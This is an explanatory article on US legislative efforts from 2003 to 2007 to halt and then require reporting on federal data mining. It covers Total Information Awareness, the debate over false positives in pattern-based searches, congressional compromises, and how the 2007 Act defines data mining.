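# From the Data-Mining Moratorium Act of 2003 to the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007

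## The 2003 moratorium bill and the case for stopping first

The Data-Mining Moratorium Act of 2003 was a United States Senate bill that would have halted data mining at the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security until Congress passed a law allowing it. Data mining, in the broad sense, means using computers to find unknown patterns in large sets of data. Senator Russ Feingold of Wisconsin introduced the bill on January 16, 2003, and it never left committee. Congress later passed a narrower Feingold proposal, the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007 (the 2007 Act). It requires federal agencies to report every year on their searches for patterns of terrorism or crime, but does not stop any program.

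The bill's main target was Total Information Awareness (TIA), a program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon. DARPA set up an Information Awareness Office in January 2002, after the September 11 attacks had raised doubts about the government's ability to detect other terrorist cells. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Mining and Homeland Security*, a 2008 overview for members of Congress, TIA planned five years of research in three areas: rapid translation of foreign languages; software to search vast amounts of data for patterns suggesting terrorist activity, with tools to control access and detect misuse; and software to help analysts in different agencies work together. The pattern searches might have covered visa applications, car rentals, driver's license renewals and airline ticket purchases. DARPA maintained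 that it was only building prototypes, using data the government could legally obtain, and that it would do no operational data mining itself.

Opposition grew soon after John Poindexter, the head of the office, presented TIA at a conference in August 2002. Poindexter was a retired admiral best known for the Reagan-era Iran-Contra scandal, and the program's logo showed an all-seeing eye on top of a pyramid, looking over the globe. In November Senator Dianne Feinstein warned of "an Orwellian America" in which the government tracks a person's every move. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Senators Seek Moratorium on Government Data-Mining* (2003), a press release from a digital-rights group that opposed TIA, lists Chuck Grassley, Tom Harkin and Susan Collins among the other worried senators, who came from both parties. It also cites DARPA documents showing $240 million in spending on TIA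 for fiscal years 2001 to 2003.

### What S. 188 would have stopped

In *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, Feingold (2003) put the text of the bill, S. 188, into the *Congressional Record* with a speech in its favor. Jon Corzine, Ron Wyden and Bill Nelson of Florida cosponsored it. The bill opens with five findings, including that advanced technology is essential in fighting terrorism, but that nobody has demonstrated that government data mining is an effective way to prevent it.

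The moratorium, in section 3, would have bound every officer and employee of the Defense and Homeland Security departments. It covered TIA and any other data-mining program at Defense, but only programs similar or related to TIA at Homeland Security. The Electronic Frontier Foundation thought the Homeland Security provision might include CAPPS II, a planned system for screening airline passengers. The Justice Department, including the FBI, could have continued data mining.

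The halt extended to research and development. That phrase was probably the most consequential in the bill, because TIA was a research program and a ban on use alone would have left most of it running.

The halt would have lasted for each department until Congress enacted a law "specifically authorizing data-mining by such department." The bill set no expiry date, so the ban would have stayed in place if Congress did nothing. In his speech, Feingold described a suspension until Congress had thoroughly reviewed TIA and the practice of data mining. The bill's text was stricter, since a review alone would not have lifted the ban. It was also looser in one respect, because Congress could have authorized data mining without any finding that the method works.

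Section 4 would have required the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the head of every other federal agency that used or was developing data-mining technology to submit one report within 90 days of enactment. This requirement covered more agencies than the moratorium. Each report would have described the agency's activities, its plans, and its rules for protecting privacy and ensuring that it collected only accurate information. Feingold's later bills kept the reporting requirement but dropped the moratorium.

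Section 5 exempted computer searches of public information and those "based on a particularized suspicion of an individual." The exemption for suspicion kept ordinary detective work legal, so an agent who already had grounds to suspect someone could still run that person's name through a database. The exemption for public information is less clear, because the bill did not define the term or say whether it covered records that anyone can buy from a data broker. The bill also did not define data mining, which critics later held against it.

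### Feingold's argument

The speech gives the reasons for stopping first. Set out as premises and a conclusion, they run roughly like this:

1. There is no evidence that data mining will prevent terrorism.
2. Its errors would fall on innocent people. Feingold's example was a credit agency that puts John R. Smith's data on John D. Smith's report. The fear was detention. Feingold counted more than 1,100 people jailed after September 11, often for months, none of them charged with orchestrating or aiding the attacks.
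3. Assurances of restraint are not enough. The administration had offered the same assurances for the USA PATRIOT Act, the 2001 law that widened surveillance powers, and in Feingold's view had not kept them.
4. So the administration bears "a heavy burden of proof" and must suspend the project until Congress can decide whether the benefits are worth the cost to privacy.

The argument does not depend entirely on data mining being useless. Feingold conceded that a police state would catch more terrorists, but said that most Americans would not want to live in one. Proof that data mining works would therefore answer the first premise without settling whether the gain justified the loss of privacy. The first premise still matters a great deal, because if pattern searches cannot find terrorists, nothing offsets that loss. In 2003 Feingold supported this premise with little more than an assertion.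 The fuller public argument came in and around a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing in January 2007.

### Can a search for patterns find terrorists?

The dispute concerns pattern-based searches, which start from a pattern or anomaly and look for people who fit it. Subject-based searches start from a known person or identifier and look for anything linked to it. Hardly anyone in the debate objected to using these against real suspects.

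Jonas and Harper (2006), in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining*, argued that pattern-based searches are the wrong tool for finding terrorists. Jeff Jonas was a chief scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper directed information policy at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. They reasoned that prediction software needs past cases to learn from. Companies that study shoppers have millions, and models of credit-card fraud draw on many thousands of known frauds a year. Major terrorist incidents occur only once or twice every few years, and each is planned and carried out differently. Jonas and Harper concluded that these cases are too few and too different for any software to learn what preparation for an attack looks like.

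An agency without a pattern to search for might instead investigate anyone whose calls, travel or purchases are unusual. Jonas and Harper thought this could work worse than searching at random, since terrorists could defeat it by behaving as normally as possible. They also found it offensive in a free country, where everyone ought to be an outlier in some sense.

Feingold (2007), in *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions*, drew the same contrast with credit cards and added that banks can check the software's guesses against past cases. They have records of millions or even billions of transactions and largely know which were fraudulent. For sleeper cells, the government has "just a handful of individuals" whose past actions it can analyze.

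Jonas and Harper's most concrete case is Hank Asher, the owner of a data company called Seisint. In the days after September 11, Asher searched the company's records for people with traits that might suggest ties to terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. The search produced a list of 1,200 names, five of which belonged to hijackers. Jonas and Harper read this as a false-positive rate above 99 percent, meaning that more than 99 percent of the people flagged were innocent, even though the attackers and their methods were already known. Their reading is a little ungenerous, because five hijackers in 1,200 names is a far higher concentration than in the population at large. Hindsight is the bigger problem, because nobody can tell how much of the result came from the method and how much from knowing what the attackers had been like.

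They proposed following known leads. Two of the hijackers, Nawaf al-Hazmi and Khalid al-Mihdhar, were already on a government watchlist in August 2001, and al-Hazmi's name and address were in the San Diego phone book. Shared addresses, credit cards and frequent-flyer numbers linked these two to others in the plot. S. 188 would have left such a search legal because the search began with suspicion of particular people.

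### The arithmetic of rare events

The rarity of terrorists causes a separate problem, which would remain even if someone built a good test. Suppose, for illustration, that a country of 300 million people has 1,000 terrorists and a test that flags 99 percent of them and clears 99 percent of everyone else. Nobody has such a test.

The test flags 990 of the 1,000 terrorists and misses 10. It also flags 1 percent of the other 299,999,000 people, which is 2,999,990 innocent people. About one in 3,000 of those flagged is a terrorist, compared with one in 300,000 in the whole population, but investigators still have a list of about three million names.

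Versions of this calculation circulated from the start. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, quote one from *Scientific American* with the same 1,000 terrorists and 99 percent success rate, in which 2.8 million innocent people are flagged. Jonas and Harper compared the problem to medical testing, arguing that a doctor would not screen everyone for a rare disease if each positive result meant a biopsy and most people who tested positive were healthy.

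Kim Taipale, who ran a small research center on technology and security policy, gave the main reply at the 2007 hearing. In *The Privacy Implications of Government Data Mining Programs*, Taipale (2007) accepted the arithmetic and gave a similar example, in which a 99.9 percent accurate test produced about 300,000 false positives. But Taipale argued that it was a mistake to assume a real system would apply one test to one database and then act against everyone it flagged.

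A better design works in stages. It begins with a group in which terrorists are more common than in the general population. A simple screen then flags people in that group. It is set to miss few terrorists, so it produces many false positives. Only the people it flags go on to a more accurate test, which needs more data about each of them. Whenever a later stage identifies a real terrorist, analysts trace that person's links to find associates whom an earlier stage missed. Early stages could run on records with the names removed. A flag would justify further investigation but would not be treated as proof of guilt.

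In the hypothetical country, a second test with the same accuracy and independent errors would clear 99 percent of the innocents whom the first had flagged:

| | Innocents flagged | Terrorists flagged | Terrorists missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One test | 2,999,990 | 990 | 10 |
| Second test, independent errors | about 30,000 | 980 | 20 |
| Second test, identical errors | 2,999,990 | 990 | 10 |

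If the errors are independent, about one flagged person in 32, or about 3 percent, is a terrorist, which is no longer an absurdly low rate. Taipale pointed to a 1971 case in which a federal court accepted the use of hijacker profiles although only 6 percent of the people searched were armed.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. It means that being wrongly flagged once makes an innocent person no more likely to be wrongly flagged again. But someone who looks suspicious because their credit file was mixed up with a stranger's will look suspicious to any test that reads the same file. So will someone who often travels to a war zone for work or wires money to relatives there. If the second test cleared only half of the innocent people flagged by the first, 1.5 million would remain. How far the number falls depends on how much new evidence each stage adds, which requires more personal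 data.

Critics of TIA had relied on the same assumption. An association of computer scientists had told Congress that monthly screening with a 99.9 percent accurate system could wrongly identify as many as 3 million citizens a year. Jensen and colleagues pointed out that this estimate treats each month's errors as largely independent, which is unlikely because the system would keep flagging the same innocent people. The assumption may inflate the total as much as tenfold.

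Taipale's technical support came partly from that paper. Jensen and colleagues simulated a system that uses the connections between people, ranks them by score instead of sorting them into terrorists and non-terrorists, and makes several passes through the data. Accuracy improved greatly, and the later passes needed much less data. They cautioned that their model was extremely simple, meant only for illustration, and not a defense of any proposed system. A DARPA program paid for part of their research. Taipale acknowledged that more research in real systems was needed to learn whether the costs could fall to an acceptable level.

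Taipale answered the complaint about too few past cases by arguing that software need not learn from attacks. It can look for the far more common lower-level activity that comes before them, such as identity theft, money transfers, front businesses and weapons purchases, and combine the results. This reply is fair but partial, because a model trained on identity theft finds identity thieves, and very few of those are terrorists. In Taipale's own example, a tie to a known suspect narrows the field. A system screens all frequent-flyer accounts, picks out the shared ones, then keeps those linked to something like a phone number that suspected terrorists have used. That last step is largely the kind of search that Jonas and Harper recommended. Taipale said as much in a footnote, and regarded the line between the two kinds of search as mostly artificial.

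### Proof before research, or research before proof

Taipale also replies that nobody can prove a technology works before developing it, so proof cannot be required first. This seems right as an objection to S. 188, which would have halted research as well as use. The case for the bill rested on a lack of evidence, but the bill would have stopped the two departments from doing the work most likely to produce that evidence.

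At the hearing printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Balancing Privacy and Security* (2007), the chairman, Patrick Leahy, asked for any scientific study showing that government data mining could predict terrorism. Harper knew of none. James Carafano of the Heritage Foundation, who was friendlier to the technology, did not name one either and said the literature gave no definitive answer about its potential. The committee had an anecdote instead. Border officers at Chicago's O'Hare airport, reportedly using a system that scores travelers for risk, had turned away a man who was later said to have carried out a car bombing in Iraq. Harper had heard from a reporter that the system might have marked the man as someone likely to overstay a visa, which would make the case a poor example of detecting terrorists. In a written answer after the hearing, Harper (2007) added that secrecy made it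 hard to know which programs used data mining at all, let alone whether it worked.

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later sided with the skeptics. Reason (2009) reported that the committee did not object to data mining directed at specific suspects, but did object to scanning the general population for alarming patterns. The committee wrote that finding terrorists' digital tracks automatically is not possible. Feingold's first premise has therefore held up well as a description of the public evidence, though it is weaker as a reason to forbid research.

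Leslie Harris, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a privacy group, took a position between the two. In *Statement of Leslie Harris*, Harris (2007) proposed letting research and development continue under congressional oversight. But no agency could use a pattern-based tool against US citizens until it had shown that the tool works and Congress had authorized it, with rules for privacy and due process. Congress had already imposed similar conditions on Secure Flight, the successor to CAPPS II, and Harris wanted them applied across the government.

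This keeps Feingold's burden of proof and meets Taipale's objection to it, but two difficulties remain. The first is how to decide whether a tool is effective. When Senator Arlen Specter asked about this, Harris could say only that agencies or Congress would have to set criteria. The second is that research may need real records. Bob Barr, a former Republican congressman, told the committee that privacy is invaded when private information enters the database, before any name comes out. On that view, a trial run on real people's data already does part of the harm, so an exemption for research would allow more harm than it seems to.

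### What Congress did instead

S. 188 went to the Senate Judiciary Committee on the day Feingold introduced it, and the bill tracker Legilist (2003) shows no action after that.

Congress restricted TIA through spending bills rather than S. 188. The day before Feingold introduced S. 188, Wyden had offered an amendment to a large appropriations bill to suspend TIA's funding until Congress reviewed the program. A version of the amendment became law on February 20, 2003. It required the Secretary of Defense, the Attorney General and the Director of Central Intelligence to send Congress a joint report on TIA within 90 days. By the time the report came in May, the Pentagon had renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness.

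In September Congress went further and prohibited funding for TIA as a whole in the defense appropriations act for fiscal year 2004. The ban did immediately for one program what S. 188 would have done for all data mining at the Defense Department. But according to the Congressional Research Service, section 8131 of the act let unspecified components of TIA continue in the department's classified budget, subject to restrictions on processing and analyzing information about US citizens. Harris told the Senate in 2007 that many of the components had moved into classified settings instead of ending. Jonas and Harper, citing a February 2006 article in the *National Journal*, wrote that research on predicting attacks from government databases and personal records had gone to a group linked to the National Security Agency.

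## How the ban became a reporting duty, 2003 to 2007

On July 31, 2003, about two months before Congress cut off TIA's funding, Feingold turned from a ban to a reporting duty by introducing the Data-Mining Reporting Act of 2003, S. 1544. His speech reused much of the case for S. 188, but the new bill was much milder. Every federal agency that used or developed data mining could continue, but would have to send Congress a public report each year.

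Feingold gave no reason for the change. S. 188 had stalled in committee, and the Senate had already temporarily blocked money for TIA, so a wider ban may have seemed hopeless and less urgent.

### A report instead of a halt

The 2007 version of the bill, S. 236, "does not end funding for any program," Feingold told the Senate, and it sets no rules for using the technology. He had said almost the same of S. 1544.

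A ban and a reporting law differ mainly in what happens when Congress does nothing. Under S. 188, the ban would have stayed in place, so the two departments would have had to persuade Congress to act. A reporting law leaves every program running unless someone gets a new law or a funding cut through both chambers. The burden of proof that Feingold had placed on the administration in January 2003 therefore fell on its critics. In return, the critics would get information, which Feingold hoped Congress would use to review each program, decide which should continue, and judge whether the country needed new privacy rules.

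| | S. 188 (January 2003) | S. 1544 (July 2003) | S. 236 (January 2007, as introduced) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halt | Defense and Homeland Security | None | None |
| Agencies that must report | All that use or develop data mining | All that use or develop data mining | All that use or develop data mining |
| Frequency | Once | Every year | Every year |
| First report due after enactment | 90 days | 90 days | 180 days |

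Annual reports improved on the single report in S. 188, which would soon have gone out of date. But they only partly addressed Feingold's complaint that Congress was learning about programs after agencies had spent millions of dollars on them. S. 236 covers development as well as use and requires target dates, so a long research project should appear in a report before it goes into operation. However, an agency can start a program without waiting for Congress to read the report. A program that starts the day after one report could run for almost a year before the next one is due.

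S. 1544 also contained a requirement that later disappeared. Agencies had to describe how they would tell people that a program used their personal information and how those people could opt out, or explain why they had no such procedures. An opt-out makes little sense in a search for terrorists, who could use it to avoid detection, so most agencies would presumably have written the explanation. Notice matters more, because people who don't know that a program uses their records have no reason to check them for errors. S. 236 instead requires agencies to describe "redress procedures". The Congressional Research Service lists the notice and opt-out requirement in its summary of S. 236, but the printed bill does not contain it.

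Two other senators proposed firmer limits that summer. Wyden had already tried a reporting requirement, which produced the Pentagon's May 2003 report on TIA. According to *Wyden Introduces Personal Data Disclosure Bill*, a 2003 news article, the senator said the report failed to show how TIA would adequately protect the personal information of law-abiding Americans. Wyden's next bill, S. 1484, would have required six officials, including the Attorney General and the director of the FBI, to explain in detail how they used databases for law enforcement or intelligence. It would also have barred any agency from running a search based solely on a hypothetical scenario of who might commit a crime or threaten national security.

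This restriction was more precise than S. 188's. It targeted speculative searches, the kind that Jonas and Harper would later call useless against terrorists, and did not halt research itself. But because of the word "solely," an analyst with one real tip could have combined the tip with a scenario and searched on both.

In S. 1552, Lisa Murkowski of Alaska proposed the broadest limit, a moratorium on data mining across the federal government. It would have covered the Justice Department and the FBI, which S. 188 did not. Neither Wyden's bill nor Murkowski's became law.

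### The count of 199

In May 2004 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported that 52 federal agencies were running or planning 199 data-mining efforts. Sponsors of the reporting bills often cited this count. According to Feingold, more than 100 of the efforts relied on personal information and 29 were intended to investigate terrorists or criminals.

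Leahy usually led with the total. At the Senate Judiciary Committee's January 2007 hearing, he asked people to consider the 199 programs and said that data mining had "exploded" in recent years, although a single count cannot show growth. He also said that the databases were "billed, of course, as counterterrorism tools" and that the overwhelming majority of them used personal information about ordinary citizens. If he meant all 199, his description went well beyond the audit's findings, because only about one in seven programs were meant to find terrorists or criminals.

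Feingold used the audit more carefully, partly to explain what the bill left out. Many of the 199 data-mining efforts managed resources or looked for fraud and waste in government programs without using information that identified people, and Feingold did not want reports on those. The bill was about something closer to the 29, so it was a smaller measure than the talk of 199 suggested.

The count was still useful as evidence of how little Congress knew. By January 2007, Congress also had a follow-up audit of five programs, a brief report from the Homeland Security inspector general, and one from that department's privacy office. Feingold complained that the information had arrived "haphazardly," with few details on how well the programs worked or what could happen to the people they flagged. Sometimes senators had to write and ask for information, and the night before the hearing Feingold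 received a reply from the Director of National Intelligence about a data-mining project called Tangram. The Director described Tangram as research with "a real risk of failure" and promised that nobody would deploy its tools without consulting the office's civil liberties officer, but Feingold reported no similar promise about Congress.

### Partial steps

Feingold and John Sununu, a New Hampshire Republican, reintroduced the reporting bill in 2005 as S. 1169. Leahy later said it "received no attention."

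In July 2005 Representative Howard Berman, a California Democrat, offered an amendment requiring a report on data mining across the government. It was attached to the bill renewing the USA PATRIOT Act, and the House adopted it by 261 votes to 165. Republicans held the majority, so dozens of them must have voted for it. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the conference that reconciled the House and Senate bills narrowed the requirement to one report covering only the Justice Department. That requirement became section 126 of the renewed act.

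The Department of Justice's *Report on "Data-Mining" Activities* (2007) was due on March 9, 2007, and the department sent it on July 9. It identified seven initiatives that met the legal definition but described only six. The FBI was to lead the seventh, with some money expected from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the two were still discussing its policies and procedures. The department promised a supplement later. The omission fits a little awkwardly with the theory behind reporting, since Congress could have the most influence on a program whose rules are still open.

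One of the six, the FBI's Identity Theft Intelligence initiative, analyzed information that people had volunteered knowing it might go to law enforcement. The department wrote that analysts checked the results of all such searches, that investigators then reviewed them, and that nobody acted on the output alone. It also argued that pattern searches can protect privacy because they narrow the group of people who might face more intrusive investigation. This argument is fair if investigators would otherwise have looked closely at everyone in the group, but weaker if they would have looked at no one.

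Section 126 made the report less informative than it might have been. It required agencies to assess how well each technology's quality controls were likely to work, whereas Feingold's bills called for an assessment of whether the data mining itself would produce accurate and valuable information. An agency could fully meet the requirement in section 126 without offering any evidence that its searches find criminals.

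The law also exempted publicly available databases, which the department took to include those the public can use for a fee, so a search that drew only on a commercial data broker's records might not count. Still, the department said that some of the information in the reported initiatives came through contracts with data brokers. Feingold's bills closed the gap by exempting only information that anyone can get without paying.

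The department did volunteer something. It described several other systems that fell outside the definition but that people might think of as data mining.

Meanwhile, Feingold tried to add reporting requirements to the Homeland Security spending bills. One amendment had already led to the privacy office's report of July 2006. In 2006 Feingold won Senate approval for another requirement, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it from the bill and directed the department's privacy officer to write a report instead. After three years of effort, the sponsors had obtained reports from two departments, but the rest of the government still had no standing duty to report.

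### Into the 9/11 bill

The November 2006 elections gave Democrats control of the Senate. Leahy took over the Judiciary Committee and made data mining the subject of its first hearing, on January 10, 2007. Feingold introduced S. 236 the same day, with Sununu, Leahy and Daniel Akaka of Hawaii.

The provision that became law was added to a different bill, S. 4, a large measure to carry out the remaining recommendations of the commission on the September 11 attacks. When the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee worked on S. 4 on February 15, Sununu and Akaka proposed adding a reporting requirement based on S. 236, and the committee agreed unanimously, according to *Sununu Secures Approval Of Data Mining Reporting Measure* (Office of Senator John Sununu, 2007).

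The Justice Department objected to the legislation in a letter that Richard Hertling, the acting assistant attorney general, sent to Leahy on February 28. Hertling called the legislation "largely duplicative" of section 126 and so broad that it "might be read to include a wide range of normal, everyday investigative techniques." He said that the Department of Homeland Security shared many of these concerns (quoted in Nakashima, 2007, *Senate Bill Would Mandate Disclosure of Data Mining*, *Washington Post*).

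The charge of duplication was weak, because Section 126 required a single report from one department, while the new bill required annual reports from every department. The department later missed its deadline for the Section 126 report, and Leahy called the delay "more stonewalling." The concern about breadth was stronger. S. 236 excluded searches for a named person, but its definition began with any "query, search, or other analysis," which could cover a detective who sorts burglary records once to look for a pattern.

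An FBI scandal that broke the same month is relevant to whether reports to Congress work. An audit by the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI had improperly gathered telephone and financial records using national security letters, demands for records that need no judge's approval. Congress had ordered the audit in the PATRIOT Act renewal, over the administration's objections. Specter said in the Senate debate of March 13, printed in the Congressional Record's *Improving America's Security Act of 2007* (2007), that without the audit "we would not have found out what was going on."

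This supports the sponsors only up to a point. The inspector general also found that the FBI's reports to Congress had significantly understated how many letters it sent. An independent audit uncovered the problem that the FBI's reports had obscured, but S. 236 relied on agencies to report on themselves.

### The compromise of March 13

Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, proposed an amendment to the requirement in S. 4. The Congressional Record's *Daily Digest* (2007) gives the amendment's purpose as protecting patents, trade secrets and confidential business processes from disclosure, and narrowing the definition of data mining. Feingold responded with an amendment to Kyl's, and the Senate accepted both by unanimous consent on March 13. Feingold's text replaced the main part of Kyl's and canceled the version the committee had approved in February.

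Kyl got much of what the amendment proposed. The new definition covered only "a program involving pattern-based queries," and it excluded searches meant solely to detect fraud in government programs or to protect government computers. The definition also addressed some of Hertling's complaint and put into law the exception for fraud programs that Feingold had described in January.

The larger concession let agencies keep more of their reports secret. In S. 236 as introduced, only classified information could go into the annex, the part of the report that the public does not see. The compromise also allowed sensitive law enforcement information, proprietary business information and trade secrets. Much of what police agencies know about their own methods is sensitive without being classified, so this change probably kept more from the public than the narrower definition did.

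Feingold secured a few additions in return. Agencies with a privacy officer had to involve that officer in the report. They also had to discuss how they would make sure their information was complete as well as accurate, and how they would guard against harm from errors.

The Congressional Record shows that Congress amended the bill before adopting it, although the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote in a 2025 paper that there were no amendments. The changes lasted, and the definition now in the U.S. Code's *Federal agency data mining reporting* opens with the words of the March compromise.

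### The fight over leaks

Kyl also wanted to punish anyone who leaked the reports' contents, and this caused a bigger dispute than the reports themselves. His draft amendment to S. 236 (Kyl, 2007) would have expanded section 798 of the federal criminal code, part of the Espionage Act, to cover classified information about any US effort to identify, investigate or prevent terrorist activity, not just data mining. The text reprinted by MNCOGI (2007), a Minnesota open-government group, sets a penalty of up to 20 years in prison. The Sunshine in Government Initiative, which campaigned against the draft, objected that it would create an "Official Secrets Act" and criminalize publishing classified information, without any public hearing.

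Kyl withdrew the draft on February 28. Two days later, he offered a narrower version as an amendment to S. 4 (Aftergood 2007, *Kyl Amendment on Leaks is Withdrawn, Amended, Reintroduced*). It targeted congressional employees and other authorized people who knowingly disclosed classified information from reports to Congress. *Legislation Criminalizes Disclosures of Classified Information* (Madia 2007) reports that open-government groups still strongly opposed it. The data-mining text that the Senate accepted on March 13 has no penalty for leaks.

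The dispute resumed in April, when the Judiciary Committee took up S. 236 after a six-week delay. According to Government Executive's *Panel votes to require agencies to report data mining activities* (2007), Kyl now asked for fines and two-year prison sentences for members of Congress or their staff who leaked classified material from an annex. Feingold replied that existing laws already covered such leaks and that changing them would require hearings, but Kyl said those laws had loopholes. The committee rejected Kyl's amendment by voice vote. It then approved, 10 to 9 on party lines, a Feingold amendment listing the criminal statutes that already applied.

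The committee approved S. 236, with Feingold's clarifying changes, by voice vote. But the Senate had passed the reporting requirement a month earlier as part of S. 4, and S. 236 never became law on its own.

### The final votes

The House version of the 9/11 bill had no data-mining provision, so the requirement had to be negotiated in conference. Negotiators had cut down Berman's and Feingold's amendments in earlier conferences, but this time the requirement stayed in the final bill. The Senate approved the bill 85 to 8 and the House 371 to 40, and President George W. Bush signed it on August 3, 2007.

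Those margins are weak evidence of what Congress thought of data mining, because members were voting on a long bill that also dealt with emergency communications, security grants and visas. Judd Gregg of New Hampshire made the fullest case against S. 4 in the debate of March 13, and did not mention data mining. He objected to bargaining rights for airport screeners, to a formula that sent too much grant money to low-risk places, and to wider access to classified intelligence, because Congress, he said, "tends to be a sieve." The clearest vote on data-mining reports alone is the House's 261 to 165 vote in 2005, for a broader requirement that never became law.

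## What the 2007 Act counts as data mining

Each agency decides whether its own programs meet the 2007 Act's definition of data mining, and if none do, it has nothing to report. The definition therefore determines much of what Congress and the public learn about these programs. It is far narrower than the ordinary meaning in most respects, but slightly wider in one.

### The definition, part by part

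Under the text in the U.S. Code, an activity is data mining only if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It is "a program involving pattern-based queries, searches, or other analyses" of one or more electronic databases.
2. A federal agency conducts the analysis, or someone outside the government does so on its behalf.
3. The aim is to "discover or locate" a predictive pattern or anomaly that indicates terrorist or criminal activity "on the part of any individual or individuals."
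4. The analysis is not subject-based. It does not retrieve information by using a specific person's identifiers, or inputs associated with a specific person or group.
5. The purpose is not solely to detect fraud, waste or abuse in a government agency or program, or to protect a government computer system.

The word "locate" makes the Act's definition of data mining broader than the usual one. In an example from the Congressional Research Service, an analyst guesses that people who buy hammers also buy nails, then checks the sales records. This is not data mining in the usual sense, because the analyst already has the pattern in mind. The Act seems to cover such searches, since a program can "locate" a pattern that is already known.

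The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has applied the definition in roughly this way. The DHS Privacy Office's *Data Mining* (2008), the department's first full report under the Act, lists three programs. The Automated Targeting System screens cargo and travelers at the border, largely with rules that people wrote. A second system looks for odd prices and other anomalies in trade records that may point to money laundering. The department says this system is not meant to predict anyone's behavior, but finding anomalies was apparently enough for it to count as data mining. The third, the Freight Assessment System, identifies risky air cargo.

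None of the five conditions mentions personal information. The Transportation Security Administration designed the freight system to hold none, according to the DHS Privacy Office's *2007 Data Mining Report* (2007), yet the department reported it under the Act.

The Act's definition of "database" excludes telephone directories, news reporting, legal research sources, and information that any member of the public can get without paying a fee. DHS reads this as exempting only searches that use these sources alone, so adding one government file or paid database would bring a search back under the Act.

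### How the wording changed

S. 188 did not define data mining, so officials would have had to work out for themselves what to stop. Feingold's later bills defined it, and the definition changed considerably before it became law.

| | S. 1544 (July 2003) | S. 236 (January 2007, as introduced) | 2007 Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Activity | Any query, search or other analysis | Any query, search or other analysis | A program involving pattern-based analysis |
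| Source of data | At least some outside or repurposed data | Any | Any |
| Target | A pattern indicating terrorism or other crime | A predictive pattern or anomaly indicating terrorism or crime by individuals | Same as S. 236 |
| Excluded searches | Those using a person's identifiers to learn about that person | Those using identifiers or other inputs tied to a specific person or group | Same as S. 236, plus anything "subject-based" |
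| Excluded purposes | None | None | Solely government fraud, waste or abuse, or government computer security |

Under Feingold's 2003 bill, an agency's activity counted as data mining only if at least one database came from outside the federal government, or if the information came from another agency that had first acquired it for purposes other than intelligence or law enforcement. This rule matched the main complaint about TIA, that the government would search records people had created for unrelated reasons. But an agency that mined only its own investigative files would have had nothing to report under the rule, which S. 236 dropped.

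In 2006 House and Senate negotiators told the DHS Privacy Office to use a test very similar to the old one, so the office worked under three definitions in three annual reports. The switch from a broad definition in 2006 to the negotiators' version in 2007 removed four activities from the department's list and added several new ones. A system for collecting reports of suspicious activity stayed off the 2007 list partly because it relied entirely on law enforcement data, a reason that would no longer count under the Act.

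The March 2007 compromise added the words "program" and "pattern-based" after Kyl asked for a narrower definition. These words probably exempt a detective's one-off search for a pattern. Adding "subject-based" may have changed little, because S. 236 already excluded searches that start from a person's identifiers.

The Act's exclusion for fraud went further than Feingold had suggested in January 2007, when he set aside programs that "do not rely on personally identifiable information." The enacted exclusion applies whether or not a program uses such information, so it would cover something like Project Match, a 1977 program that compared welfare and federal employment records to find government workers who were fraudulently collecting welfare.

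### Named people and unknown ones

Feingold left out subject-based searches because he considered them ordinary police work. He told the Senate that looking up an address, passport number or license plate is "a traditional investigative technique," and that asking the data broker ChoicePoint about an existing suspect is not data mining. He wanted reports on the programs most likely to threaten the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

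At the Senate Judiciary Committee's January 2007 hearing, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a former prosecutor, asked whether the two kinds of search differed meaningfully. Harris said they did, because a search that begins with a suspect leads into law enforcement, where legal procedures protect the person at some point. In a predictive search, which begins with no suspect, the government may label people and perhaps act against them without any such procedure ever applying.

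Taipale called the distinction between searches that start from a name and those that start from a pattern "sophistry, both technical- and policy-wise." In his view, how far a search intrudes depends on the amount and sensitivity of the data and how specific the query is. Whether it is fair depends on the grounds for it, the alternatives, the consequences for the person, and the chance to correct errors. Strong grounds can justify severe consequences, and weak grounds may be acceptable if the consequences are minor and errors are easy to fix. The starting point does not settle how intrusive or fair a search is. Taipale said police look for a man in a blue suit as well as for John Smith, and the tax authorities use patterns to choose whom to audit.

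The hearing gave Taipale some support. Specter asked for a specific case in which data mining had harmed someone. Leahy cited Kieran O'Dwyer, an airline pilot whose name matched one on a terrorist watchlist. Officers detained O'Dwyer 70 to 80 times over almost two years, until the pilot gave up international flights and took a five-figure pay cut. Leahy also mentioned Senator Edward Kennedy, whom airport staff had stopped 10 times because of a similar mistake. These men, the best-documented victims at the hearing, had been harmed by name matching, which Carafano said "is not data mining" and which Congress later left out of the Act's definition. Taipale suggested that data mining might help someone like Kennedy, because a low risk score could show officers that the match was probably wrong.

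This seems right about harm, but it is less helpful for drafting a reporting law. Officials must be able to tell whether a program is reportable, and weighing grounds, sensitivity and consequences would leave a lot of room for argument. But a simple test need not depend on the search method. Congress could have required a report on any program that searches the records of more than a certain number of people.

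The exclusion is also wider than Feingold's reason for it. He gave the example of a person "who is already a suspect," but the exclusion in the 2007 Act requires no suspicion, unlike the similar exemption in S. 188. An agent could look up a neighbor, a journalist or everyone on a charity's membership list, and the search would apparently fall outside the definition because it starts from specific people. Other laws may forbid such a search, but the 2007 Act would not require the agency to report it.

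EPIC (2025), the privacy group, argues that AI has made this gap more serious. Collecting and storing data now costs very little, and AI can search text, images and video faster than teams of analysts can. An agency can therefore assemble a detailed dossier on any person for any period of their life. In 2007, the labor required put some limit on how many people an agency could examine this closely. EPIC concludes that excluding all subject-based searches is at least as dangerous as excluding pattern-based ones would be.

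EPIC concedes that Congress had sensible reasons for the exclusion. Investigators look up so many people that reporting every search would be a heavy burden, and the reports could expose investigations and techniques. EPIC therefore proposes covering only subject-based data mining that may intrude on someone's privacy or other rights when the agency lacks enough evidence for a warrant.

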